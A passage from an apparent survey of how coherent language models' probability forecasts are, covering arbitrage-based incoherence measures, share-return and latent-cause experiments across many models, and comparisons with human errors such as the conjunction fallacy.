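The sum is the bettor's gain if atom *j* occurs. The minimum is the gain under the atom that is worst for the bettor, and the maximum is taken over stakes to make this worst case as good as possible. A profit of zero means that at least one probability distribution fits all the answers. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that no further test of the same answers could then show them to be incoherent. Andrews also recommends giving the model a single role for all the questions, such as "forecaster", because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

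### Profit as a distance

The profit also equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any single answer. In the example, the nearest coherent numbers are about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Each differs from the model's answer by 0.0111, and no coherent forecast is closer on all three.

To see why the profit can't exceed the distance, suppose that some coherent forecast is within *d* of every stated probability. If the bettor traded at the coherent prices, no set of bets would guarantee a profit. Moving a price by at most *d* changes the bettor's gain on that event by at most *d* times the stake. Since the stakes add up to at most 1, the guaranteed profit is at most *d*.

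Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that the bettor can always gain the full distance. The bettor plays against an imagined opponent, who chooses a probability distribution over the atoms to keep the bettor's expected gain as low as possible. The theorem implies that the outcome is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor's best reply is to stake everything on the event whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability, and the bettor gains exactly that gap. The opponent will therefore choose the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

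De Bona and Finger had earlier shown that computer scientists and philosophers were using equivalent measures of inconsistency without knowing of each other's work. Computer scientists measured how far probabilities had to move to become consistent, and philosophers measured the guaranteed loss from betting on them.

### Linear and logarithmic profit

If a model assigns probability *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, the capped-stake profit is |*a* + *b* − 1| / 2. The table compares this profit with the logarithmic profit that Paleka and colleagues use.

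| Forecasts for X and not X | Profit with capped stakes | Logarithmic profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 0.35 and 0.88 (Gemini on Taiwan) | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.500 | unlimited |

The measures differ most on extreme probabilities. With capped stakes, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its negation score the same as 0.50 and 0.60, while the logarithmic measure penalizes the first pair far more heavily. Paleka and colleagues consider the equal scores counter-intuitive in many applications, and their objection is strong for rare events. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% for the same disaster differ tenfold, but the capped-stake profit is 0.0045, the same as for forecasts of 50% and 50.9%.

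The two measures also differ in how they combine contradictions. Logarithmic profits from unrelated questions add up. With capped stakes, the bettor earns the most by putting the whole stake on the most profitable contradiction, so a model with one serious inconsistency can score the same as a model with dozens like it. The capped-stake score also shrinks when a contradiction involves more events, because the bettor has to divide the stake among them. A ten-point gap scores 0.05 between an event and its negation but only 0.025 across four bins that should add up to 1. This score is easier to interpret, since 0.02 means that at least one answer has to move by two percentage points. But it measures the worst case rather than the average, and a profit of 0.01 on one measure is not comparable to a profit of 0.01 on the other.

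### Fifteen models on share returns

Andrews and Sarkar sampled 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and picked two shares on each, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they asked the model about all 14 events that the four bins can form, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session. In the prompt, they included the share's last 60 daily returns, with dates but no company name, and asked for a probability to four decimal places.

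Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released shortly before the sample period. The average guaranteed profit over five runs was 0.0021 (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain these results.

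The probabilities in the worked example are all whole sixtieths: 0.4000 is 24/60, 0.3833 is 23/60 and 0.8167 is 49/60. The model was given 60 past returns, so it probably counted how many fell in each range and reported the fraction. It seems to have counted 24 and 23 in the two narrow ranges but 49 in the wide range that combines them, where the total should have been 47. If so, this contradiction reflects a miscount rather than two different views of the share. Andrews and Sarkar chose the example because it was particularly incoherent, so it may not be typical.

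The other 14 models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each answered the questions once. Of all the models, the guaranteed profit was lowest against GPT-OSS-120B and highest against Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of Mistral Small's 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. Mistral Small did only slightly better than a forecaster who answered 50% to everything, who would score 0.25 because the four bins would add up to 200%.

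Accuracy varied much less. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 possible pairs of models differed by more than sampling error, compared with 101 pairs for arbitrage profit. This is partly because tomorrow's share returns are hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would get a Brier score of about 0.205. Nobody can do much better, so good and bad forecasters get similar scores. Arbitrage profit, however, can fall to zero no matter how unpredictable the market is. On questions where knowledge helps more, accuracy might vary as much as coherence does.

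The two rankings largely agreed despite the narrow range of Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between profit and Brier score. Some of this agreement is mathematically guaranteed, because for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that gets a better Brier score whatever happens. Predd and colleagues proved this in 2009, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends the result to partial checks. With 14 events, an incoherence of 0.2 adds at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, to the Brier score. That is a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Memorisation could explain some of the rest, because several of the models had training data that extended past the sample period, and a model that had memorised the returns would look both accurate and coherent.

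### More links between the events

Andrews and Sarkar next asked about two shares at once. The prompt showed the recent returns of both, and the questions covered the 14 events for each share plus the 16 combinations of one share's bin with the other's. Adding a second share to the prompt was enough to raise the profit on questions about a single share. Including the 16 combinations raised it by a further 0.0024, more than the original average. Questions that linked returns on different days had a similar effect, although the length of the forecast period in the prompt also changed the answers. For example, forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

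More questions mean more chances to find a contradiction, so Andrews and Sarkar also ran a comparison with eight questions in every set. Four asked for the probability that share A would land in each of its bins. The other four each asked for the probability that A would land in a given bin and share B in a given bin. In the "linked" sets, these four questions paired one bin for A with every bin for B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that bin for A. In the "dispersed" sets, each of the four used a different bin for A, so this constraint did not apply. Profit was higher in the linked sets by 0.0010 for two shares, and by 0.0021 in a similar experiment with two days.

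The model's answers were probably about as unreliable on the dispersed sets as on the linked ones, since each question went to a separate session and the model couldn't tell which kind of set it came from. The linked sets probably just revealed more of the errors, because they add an equation, and equations catch errors that inequalities let through, as with the negation and conjunction checks. By contrast, the answers to single-share questions did get worse when the prompt showed two shares, which explains the higher profit there.

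### What the prompt changes

For the next set of experiments, Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 events and changed how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about them.

| Change | Effect on average profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each bin | Lower |
| Add instructions to count past returns, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a headline about it | Much higher |
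| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average the answers from five runs | Slightly lower |

The effects of added information fit the idea that the model mostly counts. Supplying the correct counts removes a source of error. A headline gives the model a reason to depart from the counts, and it has to set the size of that departure in 14 separate conversations without access to its answers in the others. The instructions may have had the same effect, because they told the model to start from the counts and then apply "probabilistic judgment". This is worrying for practical use because most real forecasting questions are more like the headline than a table of returns.

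Asking about all the events together reduced incoherence the most. When a single message listed all 14 events in random order, the remaining incoherence was about the size of rounding error. Asking two questions together wasn't enough, since pairs without a simple logical relation made the answers less coherent. The improvement seems to depend on whether the model can identify how the events are related. Given the whole list, it can assign probabilities to the four bins and get the other ten by addition. So the model can produce coherent forecasts for these events, but it doesn't work through the alternatives when asked about only one.

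Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the questions, so asking it again usually produces the same contradiction. The GPT-5.1 system that Yuan and colleagues tested benefited much more from pooling, probably because it ran a new news search for each forecast.

### Coffee, phone batteries and gut feelings

Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Depending on the version, the person said they had drunk coffee that morning, had a phone battery at 70%, had invested about 10% of their savings in the company, were scared about the share, were optimistic about it, loved gambling, or knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The paper lists a statistically significant increase in incoherence for every note except the one about gambling. The gut feeling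 and the optimism had the largest effects, and the guaranteed profit could rise by an order of magnitude.

The note about the gut feeling is arguably an unfair test. It accompanied every question, so the person claimed a 70% chance that an event would happen in one conversation and a 70% chance that it wouldn't in another. A forecaster who gives this opinion any weight will be incoherent across conversations. If a coherent forecaster moved every answer only 5% of the way towards 0.7, the four bins would add up to 1.09 and the guaranteed profit would be about 0.022, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual level.

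The other notes do not justify incoherent answers. Optimism about a share might reflect real information, but the person expressed the same optimism in all 14 conversations, so a single revised distribution should still fit all the answers. The coffee and the battery are irrelevant to the share. People often include such details when they ask questions in ordinary use, so the 0.0021 from the plain prompt probably understates how incoherent the model's forecasts are in practice.

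### How far these results carry

The experiments cover only scaled share returns, and the prompt includes a table of past data. A model can therefore reach coherent probabilities by counting past returns, which it can't do for a question about a blockade of Taiwan. Andrews and Sarkar also tested forecasts of returns 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, which can't be scored yet. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the next-day figure, even though the model had the same table of returns.

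The experiments with prompts used only GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because earlier tests had suggested it was unusually coherent. Other models may respond differently. A tenfold increase is easier from a base of 0.002 than from 0.2, since the profit can never exceed 1. The comparison of the 15 models used each provider's default reasoning setting, so it doesn't separate differences between models from differences in how long they reasoned. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the ranking would be the same with other prompts.

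A low profit can also come from overconfidence. Dragonevskiy applied the same measure to four small open models, asking about capital cities, mountain heights and invented objects and reading the probabilities from the first token of the answer. For the largest, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the median profit on groups of two or three related claims was 0.0001. But the model's probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, even for claims about invented objects, and such probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. The low profit also depended on using one question format at a time. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.064 against the same model by trading between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same claim.

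### The cost of testing everything

The time needed to solve the linear program grows fairly modestly with the number of events and atoms, but the number of atoms grows exponentially with the number of shares and days. One share on one day has four atoms, and one share over four days has 4⁴ = 256, which a computer can handle easily. Ten shares over four days have 4⁴⁰ atoms, or about 10²⁴, too many to write down. In general, *n* unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2ⁿ atoms.

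Better programming can't entirely solve this problem. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any probability distribution fits a list of logical statements with stated probabilities. This means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort. If all the stated probabilities are 1, the task is to decide whether the statements can all be true together, which is itself a famous NP-complete problem.

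When each statement is an "or" of at most two basic claims or their negations, a computer can quickly decide whether all the statements can be true together. Georgakopoulos and his co-authors showed that if such statements are given probabilities, checking whether those probabilities are coherent is NP-complete. Their proof uses the puzzle of colouring the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. They assign probability 1/3 to each colour at each point, and probability 1 to the statements that no point has two colours and no linked points share one. If the network has a valid colouring, these probabilities are coherent, because rotating the three colours gives two more valid colourings, and each of the three can be given a weight of 1/3. Conversely, if the probabilities are coherent, any outcome with positive weight is a valid colouring. Checking coherence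 is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. If *m* stated probabilities are coherent, some distribution that uses at most *m* + 1 atoms fits them all, so 15 atoms are enough for 14 events, however many possible atoms there are. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes column generation, which looks for the right atoms by starting with a few and adding others as needed, so the computer never has to write out the full matrix. De Bona and Finger report that such methods can handle large problems. They are still not guaranteed to be fast on every problem. Before the bettor can be sure of a profit, someone has to find the worst possible outcome for that set of bets, and Georgakopoulos and his co-authors show that this search is itself a hard problem.

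One way to reduce the computation is to check only small groups of events. Dragonevskiy notes that for groups up to a fixed size, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of events. A hundred events contain 161,700 groups of three, and each group needs only a small linear program. However, this method misses contradictions that appear only in larger groups. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates must win an election and a model gives each of them 15%. Any six of these forecasts add up to 90%, which is coherent, so a test limited to groups of six finds no contradiction. All ten add up to 150%, and a bettor who sells a tenth of a contract on each is sure to gain 0.05. Any practical test covers only a chosen set of events, and its result is a lower limit on the guaranteed profit because adding events can raise that profit but never reduce it.

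## Conjunctions and hidden causes, compared with human errors

People break the rules of probability too, and psychologists have studied their errors for half a century. In the best-known case, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

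The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions to rule out readings like this.

| Version | People | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
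| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

They proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit her better even though it becomes less probable. When people ranked eight statements about Linda, their average probability rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with separate rankings of how closely she resembled the typical member of each group. Expertise did little to prevent the mistake. Physicians made it in 91% of cases on average when they ranked possible symptoms for a patient.

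The average rankings also barely changed when some people received a list with only one of the two key statements, which is close to asking about each one separately. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent about share returns when Andrews and Sarkar put all the related questions in one message.

### Noise and the pull towards 50%

In a different account, people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. Costello and Watts (2012) called this probability theory plus noise in *Surprisingly Rational*. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, and misreads each example with a small probability *d*. If a share *p* of the examples truly fit, the person correctly counts *p*(1 − *d*) of the examples and wrongly counts another (1 − *p*)*d*, so the average estimate is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. The errors therefore move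 estimates towards the centre of the scale, as Costello and Watts (2018) describe in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*.

The Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, assumes that a person mentally samples *N* cases and reads each one correctly. Knowing that the sample is small, the person then adjusts the result towards a prior expectation centred on 50%. In the simplest version, this works like adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. The average estimate is then (*Np* + β) / (*N* + 2β), where *p* is the event's probability. With eight sampled cases and β = 1, an event with a probability of 0.30 gets an average estimate of 0.34.

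Both accounts give the same formula for the average estimate:

(1 − *k*)*p* + *k*/2

Here *k* is the strength of the pull towards 50%. It equals 2*d* in the noise model and 2β/(*N* + 2β) in the Bayesian sampler. The table shows how a pull of 20% changes a coherent set of probabilities.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| X and Y | 0.20 | 0.26 |
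| X or Y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X but not Y | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Y but not X | 0.20 | 0.26 |

These estimates still satisfy the AndOr rule, P(X) + P(Y) = P(X and Y) + P(X or Y), since both sides come to 0.76. But P(X) + P(Y but not X) should equal P(X or Y), and the first comes to 0.60 while the second is 0.50. The three separate parts of "X or Y" (only X, only Y, and both) should also add up to 0.50, but they add up to 0.70.

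Moving every term to one side shows why, since coherent answers then total zero. The pull multiplies all the underlying probabilities by 1 − *k*, which keeps their total at zero, and then adds *k*/2 to each answer. The *k*/2 added to a positive term cancels the *k*/2 added to a negative one. The AndOr rule has two of each, so its total stays at zero. The rule with "Y but not X" has two positive terms and one negative, so its total becomes *k*/2, or 0.10. Splitting "X or Y" into three parts gives twice that. The complement rule also still holds, because the pull raises one of the two probabilities by as much as it lowers the other.

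The accounts predict only averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Failure rates like those of Paleka and colleagues can't test these predictions, because a large error in either direction counts as a failure. o1-mini failed the AndOr and But checks about equally often, which is compatible with a pull towards 50% plus a lot of random variation.

An equal pull on every judgment is not enough to explain the Linda result. It moves both probabilities towards 0.5 but keeps them in the same order, so random errors should put "feminist bank teller" ahead at most half the time, not 85% of the time. Both accounts therefore need a stronger pull on conjunctions, through extra noise or smaller samples. For example, if the underlying probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", and they are pulled 20% and 40% of the way to 0.5, the average estimates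 become 0.14 and 0.22, and the order reverses. The pulls then no longer cancel exactly in the AndOr rule, although the error stays small if P(X) and P(Y) add up to nearly 1.

### The same tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied eight of these identities to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, they asked separately about the single events and their combinations, and told the model to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

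All four models showed the human pattern. Their average error was smallest for identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, and it grew with the surplus of positive terms. The larger model in each family had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent. For comparison, a Bayesian sampler that draws no samples and always answers 50% would be off by 0.5 on identities with one extra positive term and by 1 on those with two.

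This pattern is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it may seem. A model that answered 0.3 to every question would be off by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 on identities with a surplus of zero, one and two terms, and a pull towards any other fixed number would produce errors in the same proportions. The pattern shows that the models' answers varied too little from one event to another, but not why.

Zhu and Griffiths therefore also asked a model the same question five times and measured how much its answers varied. As in people, the answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. This rules out a completely constant answer, but both noise accounts predict it, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between the two. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent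 to a form of Bayesian inference. They present this link as a conjecture.

Koralus (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, suggested that larger models' mistakes might become more like people's, since the models learn from text written by people. On 61 reasoning and judgment problems, 59% of GPT-3's answers matched a theory of human reasoning, compared with 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4. The theory predicts people's correct answers as well as their errors, so a model can match it more often while getting more problems right.

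### Recognising a famous puzzle

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned its answer without being able to apply the rule elsewhere. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested for this by changing details that don't affect the logic. They gave newly generated problems to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

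In one experiment, the prompt contained the original Linda problem as a worked example, followed by a new conjunction problem. In an altered version, the worked example was about "Bob" instead. Across 500 pairs of prompts, all the models did worse when the example was about Bob. The name "Linda" seems to have helped them identify the type of problem.

The researchers judged such differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the model solved one version and failed the other. If the model solved only the original version in *a* pairs and only the altered version in *b* pairs, the statistic is (*b* − *a*) / √(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 60 and *b* = 30, it is about −3.2, which would be very unlikely if the change made no difference. Such a result indicates a real difference, but not necessarily a large one.

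Other changes produced errors more like those of people. In 400 problems about invented characters, models did worse when the added detail fitted the description than when it was irrelevant. One example describes a community leader who is passionate about his heritage. The added detail is that he is "a law enforcement worker" who also takes part in cultural preservation, or one who also learns the ukulele. The cultural detail is more tempting because it fits the description, as being a feminist does in the bank teller problem. Celebrities' names also caused errors. One problem asked whether a performer's first show was more likely to flop, or to flop and be followed by a million ticket sales. It was easier to get this wrong when the performer was Taylor Swift than when she was someone called Lauren.

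Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows that a correct answer to the original Linda problem is poor evidence that a model applies the conjunction rule in general. But their conclusion that the models are "not yet genuine reasoners" goes further than the results. Students who have read about Linda would probably also do better when a worked example reminded them of her, and that wouldn't mean they can't reason. The models tested are also from 2024, and several of the 2026 models in *OptimismBench* made no conjunction errors.

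### GPT-5 and 553 voters

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared a more recent model with people. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues had asked American participants for 78 probabilities each, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio and Trump would win Missouri. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions once for each of 553 of these participants, telling it to answer as a person of that participant's age, gender, education and home state who did not yet know the result.

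| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated above at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which the conjunction was above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" statements rated below at least one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error when the two candidates' chances in a state should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error when the four possible results in two states should add up to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

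On average, GPT-5 gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so its answers weren't coherent simply because it was repeating the known result. But it did have help making its probabilities add up. The researchers kept its seven most recent questions and answers in view, to imitate human working memory, and asked about single states first. After giving Trump 70% in a state, GPT-5 could often see that answer when asked about Biden. The GPT-5.1 system that Yuan and colleagues tested forecast opposites separately and was far less consistent about them. The two studies also differed in their questions and use of news searches, but GPT-5's near-perfect sums are better read as a result for probabilities elicited together.

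GPT-5's remaining errors also differed from people's. Simulated participants who made more conjunction errors also made more errors on "or" statements, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among real participants. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single process produces both kinds of error in GPT-5. They compare the pattern with an early model of human judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory and in which the order of judgments matters.

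A simpler explanation may be that the answers satisfy the AndOr rule. Under this rule, if the probability of "X and Y" exceeds that of the less likely event, the probability of "X or Y" falls short of that of the more likely event by the same amount. For example, if a model gives 0.6 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.35 for "X and Y", the rule gives 0.55 for "X or Y". The first combined probability is 0.05 above that of Y, and the second is 0.05 below that of X. The two error rates would therefore be equal and the correlation would be 1. GPT-5's figures are close to this, which suggests that its answers satisfy the rule even when its probability for "X and Y" is too high.

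People's probabilities for the four possible results in two states should add up to 1, but they missed that total by 1.25 on average. The noise accounts can't easily explain errors this large by a pull towards 50%, because someone who answered 50% to everything would miss by only 1. Huang and colleagues found that a quantum model with added noise fitted their data better than the Bayesian sampler did.

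Models also differ from people in how much their answers vary. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected judgments from 25 to 30 people on each of 210 everyday inferences and tested eight reasoning models on the same inferences. People gave a wide range of graded answers, and none of the models reproduced that range. This variation is separate from coherence, because people can disagree with each other even if each person's answers are consistent.

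### Inferring a hidden cause

In all of these tests, the question names the events. In practice, a forecaster often has to work out something that nobody has stated, such as whether a news source is careful or which fault has stopped a machine. Peter Potash tested this in *Latent Coherence*, a paper from October 2026, using the law of total probability. If *z* stands for the possible hidden causes, the law is

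P(X) = Σ P(*z*) × P(X given *z*)

One of the problems asks whether a textile plant will close. Three sources have reported on it, and the prompt gives their track records, how often careful and careless sources are right, and how common each kind is. The correct probability that the plant closes is 0.307. One of the sources is a local gazette, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258, which leaves 0.742 that it is careless. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These probabilities are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model gives each of the five in a separate conversation.

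Potash compared the model's direct answer for X with the answer implied by its other probabilities, which he calls the decomposition, *D*. The residual is the gap between them in log-odds:

*r* = ln( P(X) / (1 − P(X)) ) − ln( *D* / (1 − *D*) )

If a model's other answers implied 0.307 but it said 0.35 directly, the residual would be about 0.20 in log-odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The same gap in percentage points is larger in log-odds near 0 and 1, so the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%.

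There are four kinds of problem. The first three are about the reliability of sources, the diagnosis of faults, and the effect of an action when another factor influences both the action and the result. The fourth uses claims from HoVer, a set of statements that take several facts to verify, but with invented names so that a model can't answer from memory. All except the action problems come in two versions, one with exact figures and one with only words such as "usually".

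#### Separating wording noise from persistent incoherence

A residual could come from a real conflict between a model's judgments or from chance variation. To tell these apart, Potash posed 60 of the problems in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The model is persistently incoherent on a problem if the residual stays positive or stays negative across the wordings, and unstable if it fluctuates around zero.

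Let *r*ᵢₖ be the residual for problem *i* in wording *k*, and r̄ᵢ its average over the three wordings. The noise variance is the average variance between wordings:

σ² = (1/*n*) Σᵢ varₖ(*r*ᵢₖ)

Averaging three wordings leaves a third of this noise in each r̄ᵢ. Subtracting it gives the persistent incoherence:

√( max(0, (1/*n*) Σᵢ r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3) )

Suppose every problem had residuals of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, the variance is 0.01, and the persistent incoherence is √(0.09 − 0.0033), or about 0.29. If the residuals were instead 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, they would average zero, and the formula would give zero.

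The three wordings are very similar and the rest of the prompt stays the same, so an error that came from how the prompt introduces the hidden cause, for example, would appear in all three and count as incoherence. Each wording was also run only once, so the noise estimate includes both the effect of the wording and the randomness of the model's output.

#### Seven models

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Wording noise | Average lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
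|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
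| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The mean residual ignores the direction of each gap and includes noise. It is less than 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and about 6 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku is a smaller, faster model than Opus, but this one comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's errors mostly change with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Many of Gemini's errors stay the same across wordings, and asking again won't remove them. DeepSeek's answers are almost exact on most problems but consistently wrong on a few. The persistent measure squares the errors, which gives those few a lot of weight.

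This is a small study by one author. The mean residuals come from 90 problems, and the persistent measure comes from 83 tests on 57 problems. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences among Gemini, GLM and Haiku. The evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus are more coherent than those three is much stronger, and it holds up after correction for 21 comparisons.

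#### Where the errors are

The models had very little trouble with calculations. With exact figures, every model's mean residual on the source and diagnosis problems was at most 0.055. Replacing the figures with words caused little difficulty by itself, as six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the diagnosis problems. The largest errors came from the HoVer claims with verbal descriptions, where the residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These claims are true only if several linked parts are all true, so the model has to combine uncertain evidence about each part.

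The model followed simpler probability rules almost everywhere. Its probabilities for the possible hidden causes typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, even though it gave each one in a separate conversation. Unlike in the GPT-5.1 system's forecasts, all the evidence here was in the prompt, and the model ran no new searches between questions.

The models made only two notable errors on the action problems, both on the same problem. It asked what percentage of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them used slow charging. Most of the slow-charged batteries came from an older production line that did well with slow charging, so their 67% success rate was higher than the rate to expect across all the batteries. The correct answer was 60.5%. DeepSeek gave the unadjusted rate, 67.35%, although its other answers contained everything needed to calculate the correct one. GLM made the corresponding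 mistake about fast charging.

#### Opposite leans

On the HoVer claims with verbal descriptions, DeepSeek's direct answers were on average 0.19 log-odds higher than its other answers implied (a positive lean), and Gemini's were 0.32 lower. Since the claims are conjunctions, DeepSeek's lean resembles the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini's is in the opposite direction.

A pull towards 50% can't easily account for both. If the hidden cause has two possibilities and the pull is the same on every answer, the direct answer exceeds the decomposition on average by

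*k*(1 − *k*)(*p* − *m*)

where *p* is the underlying probability of X and *m* is the plain average of its probabilities under the two causes. The sign depends on the problem but not on the strength of the pull. Two models with similar underlying probabilities should therefore lean the same way on the same problems. The effect is also small. On the textile plant, a pull of 20% would produce a residual of only about 0.05.

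Most of the persistent incoherence varies from problem to problem. The shared lean accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence in every model except GLM, whose persistent incoherence is small. A fixed correction to all of a model's answers would therefore do little good. This matters for proposals such as Scientist AI, from the safety organisation LawZero, which would combine a model's probabilities for many possible explanations.

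The residual can still help to find unreliable answers. Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. When the two estimates were far apart, the decomposition was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, and the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku. Over all the problems, the decomposition was closer less than half the time for every model.

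#### Longer reasoning

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, around 400 to 500 tokens per answer. DeepSeek wrote more than thirty times as much and came third. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same problem within each model. Wordings that produced longer reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers. All seven correlations between reasoning length and coherence were between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero.

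*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reports that extended reasoning greatly improved how well models drew conclusions from evidence. This is compatible with Potash's finding that natural variation in reasoning length made no detectable difference. The paper's experiment measured performance against the best possible strategy, not agreement between a model's own answers. Potash also ran each model at a single reasoning setting, so his result doesn't rule out that a model would do much worse with its reasoning switched off.

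## Contradictory answers to reworded, negated and reversed questions

Most questions people ask a language model call for a plain answer, such as a name, a number, or yes or no. A set of yes-or-no answers is logically consistent if they could all be true together. Checking answers for consistency is a cruder test than comparing probabilities. A model that puts a claim at 51% under one wording and 49% under another has hardly changed its estimate, but it contradicts itself if it has to answer yes or no. A model that moves from 95% to 55% passes the test because it answers yes both times, even though its estimate has changed much more.

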